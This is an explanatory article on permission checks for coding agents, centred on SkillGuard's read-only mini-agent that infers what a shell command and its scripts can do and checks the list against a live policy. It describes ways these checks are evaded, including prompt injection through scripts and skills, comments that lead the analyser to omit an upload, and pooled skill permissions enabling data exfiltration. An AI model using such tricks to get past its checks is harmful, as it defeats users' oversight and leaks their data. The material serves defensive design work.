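# Read-only analysis agents that infer what a shell command can do before it runs

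## Why one shell command can need many permissions

A coding agent is a program in which a language model does software work by calling tools. Some tools read files, some edit them, and one sends commands to the shell, the program that runs them on a computer. The shell tool is the most useful and the hardest to govern. An agent can use a single command to read files, change code, install software or contact an outside service, so a user who grants permission to "run shell commands" still knows very little about what the agent might do.

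One response is to put a second, smaller agent in front of the shell to work out what a command would do before it runs. This agent can read files but can't change anything. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a "mini-agent" into a permission framework for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and data that an AI agent loads to do a kind of task.

### From proposed text to running process

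*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the loop that coding agents share. The model reads the transcript of the session so far and produces a proposal, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. For the shell tool, the argument is a string such as `git status`. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes the proposal and adds the output to the transcript, and the model then proposes its next step. A proposal has no effect on the computer until the harness executes it, so the harness is the natural place for a check.

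Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts by checking a command against a list of rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a rule can allow the command, deny it or make Claude Code ask the user about it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Because the program enforces these rules rather than the model, an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. Users can also add hooks, which are programs that the host agent calls at fixed points. Claude Code calls one type, the PreToolUse hook, before every tool call runs. SkillGuard works entirely through hooks.

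Once a command passes the check, the shell runs it with the user's rights. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the root of the problem, because the agent can reach whatever the developer can reach from the command line. According to Bouras and colleagues, an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's version history or install packages.

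The shell permission (`shell.execute` in SkillGuard) is the permission to run any shell command at all. A capability is a narrower, named class of effect that a policy can allow or deny, such as reading a file or posting data to the web. SkillGuard has a fixed list of capabilities. Bouras and colleagues instead use "capability" to mean a grant that one particular agent holds.

The gap between the coarse permission and the fine one matters more because agents don't always do what their users want. Sometimes they cause damage by accident, which Pan and colleagues include among the threats they consider. They can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This text can be in a project's README file, a source comment or the output of a test. Researchers commonly measure defences by the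 attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

### A build script with four effects

Suppose that a user asks an agent to prepare a release, and the agent proposes this command:

`./build.sh`

The ten-character command makes the shell run `build.sh` in the current directory. That file is a referenced script, meaning a file that a command causes to run but whose contents do not appear in the command text. In this constructed example, the script has four lines.

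| Line in `build.sh` | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read -r version < settings.conf` | The shell takes the version number from a settings file | Reads a file |
| `echo "$version" > version.txt` | The shell replaces the contents of the version file | Changes a file |
| `npm install` | The package manager npm fetches and installs the software that the project depends on | Installs packages |
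| `curl --data @report.json https://reports.example.com/builds` | The program curl sends a report to a web address | Posts data to the web |

The count of four effects is simplified. `npm install` also contacts a package registry and writes files of its own, and `curl` must read `report.json` before sending it.

A user might well want to answer differently for each of these four actions. Reading the settings file is harmless in most projects, and changing the version file is presumably why the user is running the command. But installing packages brings other people's code onto the machine, and posting the report sends data off it. If the shell permission is the only one available, the user must allow all four actions or give up the build.

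None of the four effects is visible in the command text, which contains no `curl`, no web address and no file name except the script's. The text also stays the same when the script changes. If an attacker replaces `report.json` in the last line with the path of a private key, the agent will still propose `./build.sh`.

### Why a command's name does not fix its effects

Scripts are the extreme case, but a one-line command can also need many permissions. One reason is that a shell accepts several commands chained in one string. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, where a routine step comes before the deletion of the whole file system. Redirection is another reason, and it is easier to miss. `echo` by itself only prints text, but the `>` in the second line of `build.sh` sends that text into a file and overwrites what was there.

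Options can also turn a reading tool into a writing tool. `sort` prints sorted lines on the screen, while `sort -o names.txt` writes them to a file. `find` lists files, and `find -delete` removes them. Anthropic names `sort`, `find`, `sed` and `git` as commands with options that can write or execute. The shell replaces an unquoted `*` with the names of matching files, so a file named `-delete` can become an option that nobody typed. Claude Code therefore asks the user when one of these commands contains an unquoted wildcard.

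Other programs exist to run the project's code. `npm test` runs whatever command the project has defined as its test. Bouras and colleagues note that `pytest`, a test runner for Python, likewise executes the project's modules when it imports them. An agent that has just edited those modules has in effect chosen what an approved test command will do.

Finally, scripts call other scripts. `build.sh` could end by calling `publish.sh`, which could call a third file, and any of them might assemble the next file's name from a variable at runtime. A reader who opens only the first file will miss what the others do.

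### Simple checks and what they miss

The simplest check allows commands by name. Claude Code splits chained commands and requires a matching rule for every part. Codex also splits a chain if it contains only plain words with no variables to expand. Splitting prevents a rule for `git add` from also allowing the second command in `git add . && rm -rf /`. But a rule that allows `./build.sh` allows whatever the file contains when it runs. Programs that launch other programs create a similar problem. A rule for everything that starts with `devbox run` (devbox sets up development environments) also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`.

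Adding arguments to the rule helps only partly. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" and shows how a rule meant to restrict `curl` to GitHub addresses stops matching when an option comes before the address, when the address begins with `https`, or when it is stored in a variable. When an allow rule fails to match, the user only has to answer an extra question, but a deny rule that fails to match doesn't block the command. A rule that forbids reading a certain file covers Claude Code's file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

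Searching the command text for dangerous words missed most source-file changes in one test. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) studies systems that promise to guide a coding agent before it first changes any source code, which requires recognising a change before it happens. The paper also examines SI2CA, a system with a different purpose, which intervenes in an agent's early turns until it has counted three commands that look like file changes. SI2CA recognises these commands by a list of fixed strings. Varun tested the list on 30 constructed shell actions. It caught six of the 21 that changed a source file. It also flagged three of the nine that left the file unchanged, because a command had rewritten the file with identical contents.

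The list contains `python -c` but not `python3 -c`. A longer list would fix that miss, but no list of words would catch every write made by a helper script. In a separate test by Varun, a Python helper changed a source file, but the command that started it contained none of the strings because the writing instruction was in another file. Varun concludes that scanning command text cannot guarantee that every write is caught, since commands can run scripts, copy files, feed one program's output into another and build paths as they run. Varun deliberately chose awkward cases, so six out of 21 does not estimate how well a text search works in daily use.

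Real agents appear to change files through helper scripts. Varun examined 136 recorded runs of Pi, an open-source coding agent, in which an existing Python file had changed although a trigger that watched for editor requests had never fired. Successful editor calls and recognisable shell writes accounted for 89 of these runs, and copy and move commands could explain another 22. In 19 of the remaining 25, the agent wrote a helper script that named the changed file and then ran the script. The recordings do not include file system snapshots at each step, so nobody can confirm that the scripts made the changes, but the sequence strongly suggests they did.

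An agent could ignore the command's text and treat every shell call as able to write. This rule misses no writes made through the shell. Varun applied it to 19 commands from public recordings, chosen because the text of a source file differed before and after each of them. It flagged all 19, while a rule based on words flagged eight. But the shell-call rule also flagged all 38 of the reading steps on either side, because the agents used the same shell tool for reading and writing. It is also too vague for permissions. It would label `./build.sh` "may write", which is true but leaves out the packages and the web address. Extending the rule to say that every shell call may also install and post would make it equivalent to the shell permission.

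The remaining option is to ask the user each time. NVIDIA warns of habituation, in which people who face a stream of requests begin to approve them without looking. Even an attentive user can tell little from a request that shows only `./build.sh`. In Claude Code, answering "Yes, don't ask again" for a shell command permanently approves that command in that project directory, so the approval still applies after the contents of `build.sh` change. A user who reads the file does learn about all four effects, and SkillGuard gives this task to its mini-agent.

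### Predicting, deciding and enforcing

People use the word "permissions" for prediction, decision and enforcement. Prediction is working out that `./build.sh` will post a report. Decision is settling whether the report may leave the machine, which depends on what is in it and what the user has agreed to. Enforcement is stopping the running script from connecting to some other address. When people confuse these tasks, they assume that a good sandbox can determine what should be allowed, or that a good prediction can stop a command from doing something.

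SkillGuard's mini-agent reads the command and the workspace scripts it references, then lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard decides by comparing this list with the live policy, which is the set of permissions in force in the current session at the time of the check. Those permissions come from default settings, the user's approvals and manifests (files in which skills declare the capabilities they need). ShellPlan, the command gate in *ParseGap* (2026), makes its prediction without a model by compiling the command text into a structured plan, which it then checks.

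An analysis can also fail partway through. SkillGuard is fail-closed, so it blocks a command when it cannot complete the check. A fail-open system lets the command run. Claude Code's sandbox is fail-open by default. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system puts on what a running program can read, write or connect to. Anthropic distinguishes it from Claude Code's permission system, which decides whether to allow a command before it runs, using the command string and, in one mode, a classifier's judgement. The operating system applies the sandbox to the process itself, so the limits hold even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same two layers in Codex, where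 the sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval. NVIDIA argues that the sandbox is indispensable because an application can inspect a tool call beforehand but cannot observe what happens once a subprocess has started.

The `./build.sh` example shows what each layer lacks. Under Codex's default local settings, a command can write in the workspace but has no network access. The script would read its settings and change the version file, but `npm install would normally fail without a connection, and the `curl` line that sends the report would certainly fail. The project would be left with a new version number and no build. If the user then allowed unrestricted network access so that the packages could install, the script would also send the report. The sandbox enforces its limits without inspecting the script, which makes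 it hard to fool but also means it can't warn anyone beforehand. Its protection also depends on how it is configured. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including the directory where many developers keep their private keys.

With a prediction, the user can learn about the packages and the report before the first line runs and can still refuse, but the prediction places no limit on the process once it starts. SkillGuard acts before the tool runs, so if its mini-agent misses the `curl` line and the policy permits the rest, only a separate sandbox could still stop the report.

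## How SkillGuard's mini-agent infers capabilities from a command and its scripts

Pan and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the Australian National University published SkillGuard in June 2026 and revised the paper in July. Much of its design comes from Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs and the phone's owner decides whether to grant the risky ones. In SkillGuard, a skill declares its permissions in its manifest, and the framework checks the agent's actions as it works. SkillGuard also regulates what a skill can load into the model's context, because text can change how an agent reasons before it calls any tool. The mini-agent belongs to the part of the framework that governs actions.

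### Where the mini-agent runs

SkillGuard doesn't need a model to identify what kind of action most tools will perform. It maps the host agent's tools to its own capabilities, so a call to the file-reading tool becomes a request to read a file. Policies refer to capabilities rather than tool names, so the same policy can work on another agent whose tools have different names. The shell tool doesn't fit this scheme because the only capability SkillGuard can assign from its name is `shell.execute`.

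SkillGuard checks a shell command in two rounds. In the first, it decides on `shell.execute` as it would on any other capability. If the policy denies the shell permission or the user refuses it, SkillGuard blocks the command without running the mini-agent. Otherwise, it starts the mini-agent and, in the second round, checks the capabilities the mini-agent lists.

This order limits the harm that a bad answer can do. The mini-agent starts only after the shell permission has allowed the command, so its list can only lead to an extra question or a block.

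### The words available for the answer

The mini-agent has to answer in terms that a policy can match, because software can't reliably compare a sentence such as "this script uploads a report somewhere" with a list of permissions. SkillGuard's vocabulary has eight groups of resources, which contain 21 "protected objects", such as files, web content and packages. Each object has one or more "specific permissions", each of which combines the object with a verb to name one capability, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`.

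Every permission also has a protection level: normal, dangerous, system or redact. The table lists all eight groups, all 21 objects and some of the permissions.

| Group | Protected objects | Examples of permissions and their levels |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | `FILE` | `READ_FILE` (dangerous), `WRITE_FILE` (dangerous) |
| Code Repository | `SOURCE_CODE`, `COMMIT` | `READ_SOURCE_CODE` (normal), `EXECUTE_SOURCE_CODE` (dangerous), `PUSH_COMMIT` (system) |
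| Network | `WEB`, `EXTERNAL_API` | `FETCH_WEB` (normal), `POST_WEB` (dangerous), `CALL_EXTERNAL_API` (system) |
| Execution | `CONTAINER`, `PROCESS`, `REPL_SESSION` | `QUERY_PROCESS` (normal), `CREATE_PROCESS` (dangerous) |
| Hardware | `CAMERA`, `MICROPHONE`, `SCREEN`, `INPUT_DEVICES` | `CAPTURE_SCREEN` (dangerous), `CAPTURE_CAMERA` (system) |
| System | `SHELL_PROFILE`, `ENV_VAR`, `SCHEDULED_JOB`, `PACKAGE` | `READ_ENV_VAR` (normal), `INSTALL_PACKAGE` (system) |
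| Secrets | `SECRETS` | `READ_SECRETS` (redact), `WRITE_SECRETS` (dangerous) |
| Agent Ecosystem | `TOOL`, `SUBAGENT`, `CONTEXT`, `POLICY` | `LOAD_CONTEXT` (dangerous), `EXPAND_POLICY` (system) |

A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's version history. A container is a packaged environment that keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine. A REPL session is an interactive prompt where the agent enters code and sees the result. An external API is another company's service that programs call directly.

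The levels roughly rank risk. The user decides whether to grant a dangerous permission. The system level covers actions with farther-reaching effects, such as installing packages or publishing commits to a remote repository. The redact level applies only to reading secrets, and its name suggests that the agent should get a masked value instead of the real one. Each permission has a fixed level, so `READ_FILE` is classed as dangerous whether the file is a shopping list or a medical record.

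Policies write the same capabilities with the object before the verb, so `POST_WEB` in the vocabulary becomes `web.post` in a manifest. `shell.execute` follows this pattern too, but the shell isn't one of the vocabulary's 21 objects. That makes sense if the vocabulary names things worth protecting, since the shell is only a way of reaching them.

### What the coverage study tested

A fixed vocabulary is useful only if it covers most of what agents do. Pan and colleagues tested the vocabulary's coverage on 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. Two authors independently read each skill and marked where it told the agent to do something concrete to a resource, such as reading a file or running a command. They noted the object of each action without looking at the vocabulary, then matched the objects to its entries. Working in this order reduced the risk that the vocabulary would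 influence what they found.

They found at least one such object in 784 of the skills. The vocabulary had an entry for 1,407 of the 1,408 occurrences.

The two readers knew the vocabulary well but sometimes labelled the same text differently. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.662, which by the usual convention counts as substantial agreement. The formula is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two people agreed and c is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A model choosing between the same labels will encounter some of the same hard cases.

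The 99.93% figure doesn't measure how well the mini-agent works. The study checked whether a word existed for each object, and people did all the reading. Testing the inference would require collecting commands with their scripts, having people write down the correct capabilities for each, and counting how many the mini-agent missed or wrongly added. None of the paper's research questions tests the mini-agent separately in this way.

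Even as a test of vocabulary, this was easier to pass than it looks. Some objects are very broad, and `FILE` alone would cover much of what any program touches. The study also counted objects, not permissions, so once `WEB` is on the list, a skill that downloads a page and a skill that uploads a database both count as covered. And the readers marked the skills' instructions to the agent. An instruction such as "run the build script" has an object, but the script's own effects may appear nowhere in the text.

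In a smaller version of the study, with 315 skills, Pan and colleagues also labelled the specific permissions. The most common was `EXECUTE_SOURCE_CODE`, with 87 of 471 mentions. That label is as coarse as the shell permission, so a mini-agent that inferred only that label would have added no information.

### From `./build.sh` to a list

Pan and colleagues describe the mini-agent in a single paragraph, where they state what it reads, what it returns and that it cannot make changes. The steps below are a reconstruction of how such an agent would get from the command to its list of capabilities, using the build script from the previous section. The list is also an illustration, not recorded output.

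The mini-agent first works out which files the command will run. A command like `./build.sh` names the script, but for one like `npm test`, the mini-agent has to look up the test command in the project's `package.json` file before it knows what to read next.

SkillGuard's mini-agent has to examine a command's scripts because the program's name alone doesn't show what the command can do. Apache Magpie, a framework of agent skills from the Apache Software Foundation, checks for overly broad permission rules and treats a rule that allows every command beginning with `bash`, `python3`, `npm run` or `uv run` as equivalent to allowing arbitrary code.

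Next it reads `build.sh` and follows any calls to other scripts until there are none left or it reaches one it can't find. The example script calls no other script directly, but it runs `npm install`, which reads `package.json`. That file lists the project's dependencies and can define commands for npm to run during installation. In this example, it lists only dependencies.

The mini-agent then turns each effect into a permission from the vocabulary.

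| What runs | Permissions | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| `./build.sh` itself | `EXECUTE_SOURCE_CODE` | dangerous |
| `read -r version < settings.conf` | `READ_FILE` | dangerous |
| `echo "$version" > version.txt` | `WRITE_FILE` | dangerous |
| `npm install` | `INSTALL_PACKAGE`, `FETCH_WEB`, `WRITE_FILE` | system, normal, dangerous |
| `curl --data @report.json https://reports.example.com/builds` | `READ_FILE`, `POST_WEB` | dangerous, dangerous |

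Without the duplicates, the mini-agent would return six capabilities: `EXECUTE_SOURCE_CODE`, `READ_FILE`, `WRITE_FILE`, `INSTALL_PACKAGE`, `FETCH_WEB` and `POST_WEB`. SkillGuard's audit log stores each capability that the mini-agent identified for a command and its result, so the output must be a list of distinct items that software can check one by one.

Several of these labels are judgement calls. The examples in the `PACKAGE` entry are `apt` and `brew` packages, which change the whole machine, while `npm install` normally puts packages in the project directory. But Pan and colleagues labelled npm installs as `PACKAGE` when they annotated a skill for building web apps, so `INSTALL_PACKAGE` looks right. The `curl` line is harder to label because `CALL_EXTERNAL_API` might apply as well as `POST_WEB` if `reports.example.com` is a service that programs call. Pan and colleagues assign both labels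 in an example about a skill that forwards email.

The level assigned to reading the settings file could change depending on how the mini-agent classifies the file. Reading an ordinary file needs `READ_FILE`, whose level is dangerous. If the mini-agent counts the file as part of the source code, the level is normal. If the file contains an access token, `READ_SECRETS` applies. All three classifications are defensible for a file called `settings.conf`, and the user's experience would differ with each.

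A script may need a capability in only some of its branches. For example, the `curl` line might run only on the company's build server and never on a developer's laptop. A cautious mini-agent would still list `POST_WEB`, along with every other capability that some branch could use, because it may be unable to determine which machine it is on. The list will therefore sometimes include capabilities that the run never uses, and the user may have to approve an upload that never happens.

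The list also leaves out details that the user may care about, such as paths and web addresses. If the attacker replaced `report.json` with the path of a private key, a competent mini-agent would add `READ_SECRETS` to the list, because it could recognize the key from its path without opening it. But if the attacker changed only the web address, the list would stay the same. SkillGuard's policies can attach constraints to a capability, such as allowed path prefixes. To apply a constraint to a line inside a script, SkillGuard needs the mini-agent to return the path or address along with the capability, but Pan and colleagues mention only capabilities.

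The list also doesn't show whether an effect serves the user's task. *SkillScope* (2026), a framework that tries to limit skills to the privileges a task needs, checks whether the user's task permits each sensitive action and whether the action is necessary to complete the task. `POST_WEB` alone isn't enough to determine either, because a user who asked for a release build might expect the report to be sent or might never have heard of it.

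*SkillScope* also points out that a skill's actions can come from its written instructions, its scripts or a combination of the two. Suppose a skill's instructions tell the agent to save a customer list as `report.json` and then run `./build.sh`, which posts that file as a build report. Each step looks ordinary, but together they send customer data off the machine. The mini-agent reads the command and the script, but unless it also opens `report.json` and recognises the customer data, it will return the same list of capabilities as it would for an ordinary build report.

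### What read-only access achieves

Reading the script has no effect on the project or on `reports.example.com`. Running it and watching is the surest way to learn what it does, but the script would send the report before anyone could stop it.

Read-only access also limits the damage from prompt injection. Skills come from third parties, and their scripts may contain text written to mislead the model that drives the mini-agent. If the mini-agent had a shell, an injected instruction could make it delete files or send them away, and the safety check would become a second route for the attack. Because it has no tools that can change anything, it cannot directly harm the machine.

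The mini-agent can still return a wrong list. A comment in a script might describe an upload as a harmless local step, or might instruct the mini-agent what to answer. If the mini-agent follows the comment, it may leave out `POST_WEB`, and SkillGuard will then check a list that doesn't include the upload. Restricting the output to known capability names would stop an attacker from passing free text through the mini-agent, but wouldn't prevent omissions. A script could also lead the mini-agent to list secrets, cameras and policy changes that the command doesn't involve, which could get a legitimate build blocked.

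When the mini-agent's list of capabilities is too short, the user has roughly the same protection as with the shell permission alone, which had already allowed the command. But a user who trusts the second check may grant the shell permission more freely than one who knows there isn't one, and is then less safe with a fooled mini-agent than with none.

Read-only access also doesn't limit which files the mini-agent may read. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that Claude Code needs two protections for private files. The operating system's sandbox stops shell commands and the programs they start from reading forbidden paths, while a deny rule stops the agent's own file-reading tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover. Magpie therefore lists sensitive locations in both the sandbox settings and the deny rules.

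The same division would apply to a mini-agent built on Claude Code's tools. If it opens files with the file-reading tool, only a deny rule keeps it away from the user's private keys. If it reads them by running commands such as `cat`, the sandbox applies, but the mini-agent then has a shell, and whether it is read-only depends on how well the sandbox is configured. The first design is simpler and seems safer. Either way, the mini-agent sends whatever it reads to its model, so if a company hosts that model, even a read-only mini-agent sends the contents of the scripts off the machine. That may be acceptable if the main agent already sends its files to the same company. A tool for fetching web pages would be harder to justify, because a request can carry information out in its URL.

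### Effects that reading cannot settle

Even a careful reader with access to every relevant file could not always complete the list. One reason is Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as open a network connection. Most build scripts are much easier to analyse than the hardest cases, and an analyser can always answer "it might", so the more common obstacles are practical.

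A script can download a program and run it. The mini-agent can see that this will happen and list `FETCH_WEB` and `EXECUTE_SOURCE_CODE`, but it can't read the program because it hasn't been downloaded yet. The server may also send different code later. Scripts that generate other scripts are less of a problem, because the mini-agent can read the generating code and try to work out what it will produce.

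Package installation is another such case, because packages can carry scripts that run when a package manager installs them, and each package can bring in others. Many of these files may not be on the machine until `npm install` runs. `INSTALL_PACKAGE` is the correct label, and its system level reflects how much it can cover, but nobody can tell from `build.sh` what the new packages will do when they are installed.

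If the last line of `build.sh` sent the report to an address held in a variable, the mini-agent could list `POST_WEB` without knowing where the data would go. The variable might come from a project file, the developer's settings or an earlier command in the same session. Similarly, a script may behave differently depending on the date, the machine or the contents of a file that another program has yet to write. The mini-agent describes the files as they were when it read them, but they may change before the shell reaches them.

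A compiled program consists of machine instructions translated from source code, so a tool that reads text can learn very little from it. If `build.sh` started a compiled program from the project's own `bin` directory, the mini-agent might guess its purpose from the name or look for the source code nearby, but it couldn't be sure that the source matched the program.

The example script, `build.sh`, runs `npm` and `curl`, but the mini-agent doesn't read those programs, and nothing in the script explains what they do. The mini-agent relies on what its model learned in training. That is probably accurate for such well-known tools, but it is less reliable for an obscure tool, a recent version with changed defaults, or a company's internal program that shares a familiar name.

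**Files outside the workspace.** Pan and colleagues have the mini-agent read referenced scripts in the workspace, the project directory where the agent is working. But a command can also run a script from the user's home directory or a system directory, and a familiar tool can take settings from those places. For instance, npm may read the address of its package registry from a file in the home directory. Letting the mini-agent read the whole disk would solve some of these cases but expose more private files to it. Apache Magpie's setup deliberately restricts access in one such case. It runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, outside the sandbox so that `gh` can use its access token, but its rules prevent both the agent and sandboxed commands from reading the file where the token is stored. An analyser under the same rules could determine that `gh` uses a token without reading the token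 itself.

In all of these cases the correct answer is partly "unknown", but SkillGuard's vocabulary has no term for that. The policy language does allow wildcards, such as `web.*` for every web capability or `*` for everything, so a mini-agent that couldn't follow a script could in principle return one of these. `*` would be accurate for a script that downloads and runs arbitrary code, but the user would again face one question covering every possible effect, as with the shell permission. Returning an error would also be accurate, and SkillGuard blocks a command when the analysis fails. But if the mini-agent overlooks what it couldn't read and returns five capabilities when the script needs six, SkillGuard can't detect the omission.

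## How SkillGuard checks inferred capabilities against the live policy and blocks on failure

The mini-agent lists six capabilities for `./build.sh`, but SkillGuard must make a single decision about whether to run the script. This step follows a fixed order and doesn't need a model. SkillGuard compares each capability with a list of permission entries, so the outcome depends on who wrote the entries and which are in force at the time.

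### What a policy contains

SkillGuard's policies are written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The basic unit is the permission entry. An invented one might look like this:

```json
{
  "capability": "file.read",
  "effect": "allow",
  "priority": 10,
  "constraints": { "workspace_only": true },
  "source": "session-default",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T17:00:00.000000Z"
}
```

The effect is `allow`, `confirm` or `deny`, and `confirm` means SkillGuard must ask the user. Constraints narrow what an entry covers. This entry covers only workspace files, and others can exclude commands that match a pattern. The source records whether the entry came from the defaults, a named skill or a user's approval. SkillGuard uses priorities to choose between conflicting entries.

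Pan and colleagues divide the entries among three documents: the workspace defaults, each skill's manifest, and the session state. The session state records the live policy that SkillGuard consults during a check.

A manifest normally comes from the skill's author, who may be the attacker. If a malicious skill declares `web.post` with the effect `allow`, SkillGuard will let it upload data, so somebody has to review the manifest before trusting it. A manifest can also set its own priorities, which could make this worse. Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, but Pan and colleagues describe nothing that stops a skill from outranking the workspace's own `deny`. Their policy language has an optional trust tier from 1 to 4 that might prevent this, but they don't explain what it does.

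### The verdict on `./build.sh`

Suppose the user has loaded a skill called `release-helper`, which tells the agent how to prepare a release. The live policy has six entries.

| Capability | Effect | Constraint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shell.execute` | allow | No command containing `rm -rf` | Workspace defaults |
| `file.read` | allow | Workspace only | Workspace defaults |
| `file.write` | allow | Workspace only | Workspace defaults |
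| `source_code.execute` | allow | None | `release-helper` |
| `package.install` | confirm | None | `release-helper` |
| `web.fetch` | allow | None | `release-helper` |

SkillGuard first checks the shell permission. The text `./build.sh` doesn't contain `rm -rf`, so the command passes and the mini-agent starts. SkillGuard then takes the six inferred capabilities in turn:

- `source_code.execute` passes because `release-helper` declares it without constraints.
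- `file.read` passes because `settings.conf` and `report.json` are both in the workspace. This assumes that the mini-agent returns the paths along with the capability.
- `file.write` passes for `version.txt`. But npm also keeps a cache in the user's home directory by default, and if the mini-agent reported that, the constraint would no longer match.
- `package.install` has the effect `confirm`, so SkillGuard offers the user "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". The user allows it once.
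- `web.fetch` passes.
- `web.post` has no entry, so SkillGuard blocks the command.

One missing permission stops the whole build, because a hook can block a tool call but can't remove a line from a script. SkillGuard blocks the script before its first line runs, so the user at least avoids a half-finished release. To get the build, the user could delete the `curl` line, add an entry for `web.post` or run the script by hand in a terminal.

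In this run, the user approved the packages for a command that SkillGuard then blocked. SkillGuard would avoid this if it checked the whole list for refusals before asking the user any questions. Pan and colleagues don't specify an order for these steps.

They also leave it unclear whether an `allow` entry is enough for a dangerous capability. Under their decision order, SkillGuard refers any dangerous permission to the user. Four of the six capabilities, including reading a file, are classed as dangerous, so the user would face four questions about one build despite the `allow` entries. Installing packages is at the system level, which the rule doesn't cover, so under a literal reading SkillGuard would allow a declared installation without asking. It seems more likely that the level guides whoever writes the policy and the effect then decides the outcome, as in the example.

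### Ask about an undeclared capability, or block it?

Pan and colleagues give two different rules that could apply to `web.post`. In their description of access control, SkillGuard refers an undeclared capability to the user, but in their description of enforcement, it blocks every action that has no matching entry. They report using the stricter rule in their experiments.

A skill for editing Word documents illustrates the stricter rule. An attacker adds an instruction to run `file_backup.py`, which sounds like a routine backup but posts the document to the attacker's server. The mini-agent reads the script and lists `POST_WEB` as a capability. The skill's manifest doesn't declare it, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

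Under the other rule, the user would get a question about a web upload. Some users would refuse, but others would agree because they assume a backup goes to a server. But asking suits `./build.sh` better, because a user who expects the report to be sent could approve it without editing a policy file.

The two passages may describe different situations, one where a user is present and SkillGuard asks, and another where nobody can answer and it blocks. In the experiments, no user was present, and Pan and colleagues automatically approved requests for capabilities that the manifest declared.

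But asking the user about undeclared capabilities conflicts with how SkillGuard handles approvals. When a user chooses "Allow this session", SkillGuard adds a grant and copies the constraints from the original entry, so that the approval doesn't cover more than the entry did. An undeclared capability has no entry, so there are no constraints to copy. Approving an undeclared `web.post` for the session would allow uploads of anything to any address until the session ended. If SkillGuard asks about undeclared capabilities, it should offer only a one-time approval.

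### Why the policy is called live

The session state changes during a session. SkillGuard fills it with the workspace defaults at the start, adds a skill's entries when the agent loads the skill, and adds a grant when the user approves something for the session. Entries can also expire. The same command can therefore get different verdicts within a few hours, even if the script hasn't changed.

| Time | State of the policy | What SkillGuard does about the upload in `./build.sh` |
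|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | No entry for `web.post` | Blocks the command |
| 10:10 | The agent has loaded a second skill, `report-uploader`, which declares `web.post` with `confirm` | Asks the user, who chooses "Allow this session" |
| 10:30 | The user's grant is in force | Allows it without asking |
| 12:00 | The grant has expired, but the skill's entry remains | Asks again |

If SkillGuard had stored the verdict from 10:00, it would have kept blocking the build after the user was willing to allow it. Storing the verdict from 10:30 would be more dangerous, because the script could then upload data after the permission had expired. Checking every time follows the principle of complete mediation, which Pan and colleagues take from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering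 the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since.

SkillGuard could more safely store the mini-agent's list. The list describes only the script, so it stays valid until the script or something it depends on changes. Reusing the list would save a model call on every repeated build, and SkillGuard could still compare it with the current policy each time. Pan and colleagues don't describe storing the list.

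### Can one skill use another skill's permissions?

In the timeline above, the agent runs `./build.sh` because of `release-helper`, but the permission to upload comes from `report-uploader`. SkillGuard allows an action if the session contains an "eligible" entry for it, but Pan and colleagues don't define "eligible", so the paper leaves open whether that permission should count.

Every entry records the skill it came from, so SkillGuard could require the entry and the command to belong to the same skill, but it would need to know which skill led to the command. The data that Claude Code sends to a hook before a shell command includes the session, the working directory, the tool and its input, and it can identify a subagent. None of the fields Anthropic lists identifies a skill. There may be no single skill to name, since the model reads the instructions of all the loaded skills together and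 a command can follow from two of them.

If SkillGuard pools the permissions of all loaded skills, a script could combine steps that no single skill's manifest permits together. For example, if one skill may read secrets and another may post to the web, the policy would let a single script read a secret and post it. The check would then get weaker with every skill the agent loads. Pan and colleagues describe how SkillGuard adds a skill's entries to the policy, but not when it removes them.

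### Failing closed when the analysis fails

SkillGuard blocks a command when a deny rule applies, the user refuses a confirmation, or the analysis fails. It blocks after a failed analysis because the command's effects are unknown.

Pan and colleagues trace this to another principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user can't work and soon complains, whereas perhaps nobody notices if the designer forgets to forbid something. Similarly, with the mini-agent, a user notices a blocked build within seconds but might never notice an upload that the analysis missed.

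"Analysis fails" is a short phrase for a lot of different events. Anyone implementing the check would have to handle at least these:

| Failure | Handling that would let the command run | Fail-closed handling |
|---|---|---|
| The mini-agent runs out of time | Use the capabilities it has listed so far | Discard the partial list and block |
| Its output is malformed | Treat the output as an empty list | Block unless the output is valid and marked complete |
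| A referenced script is missing or unreadable | Skip that file and analyse the others | Block and name the file |
| The list contains an unknown capability | Ignore the unknown name | Reject the whole list |
| The model is unavailable | Rely on the shell permission alone | Block until the model is available again |

Malformed output is the easiest failure to handle incorrectly. SkillGuard has to test whether the policy allows every capability on the list, and in most programming languages that test succeeds when the list is empty. In Python, `all([])` returns `True`. A program that turns unreadable output into an empty list would therefore approve the command. SkillGuard can't reject every empty list, because `echo hello` may need nothing from the vocabulary, so the mini-agent has to report separately that it finished.

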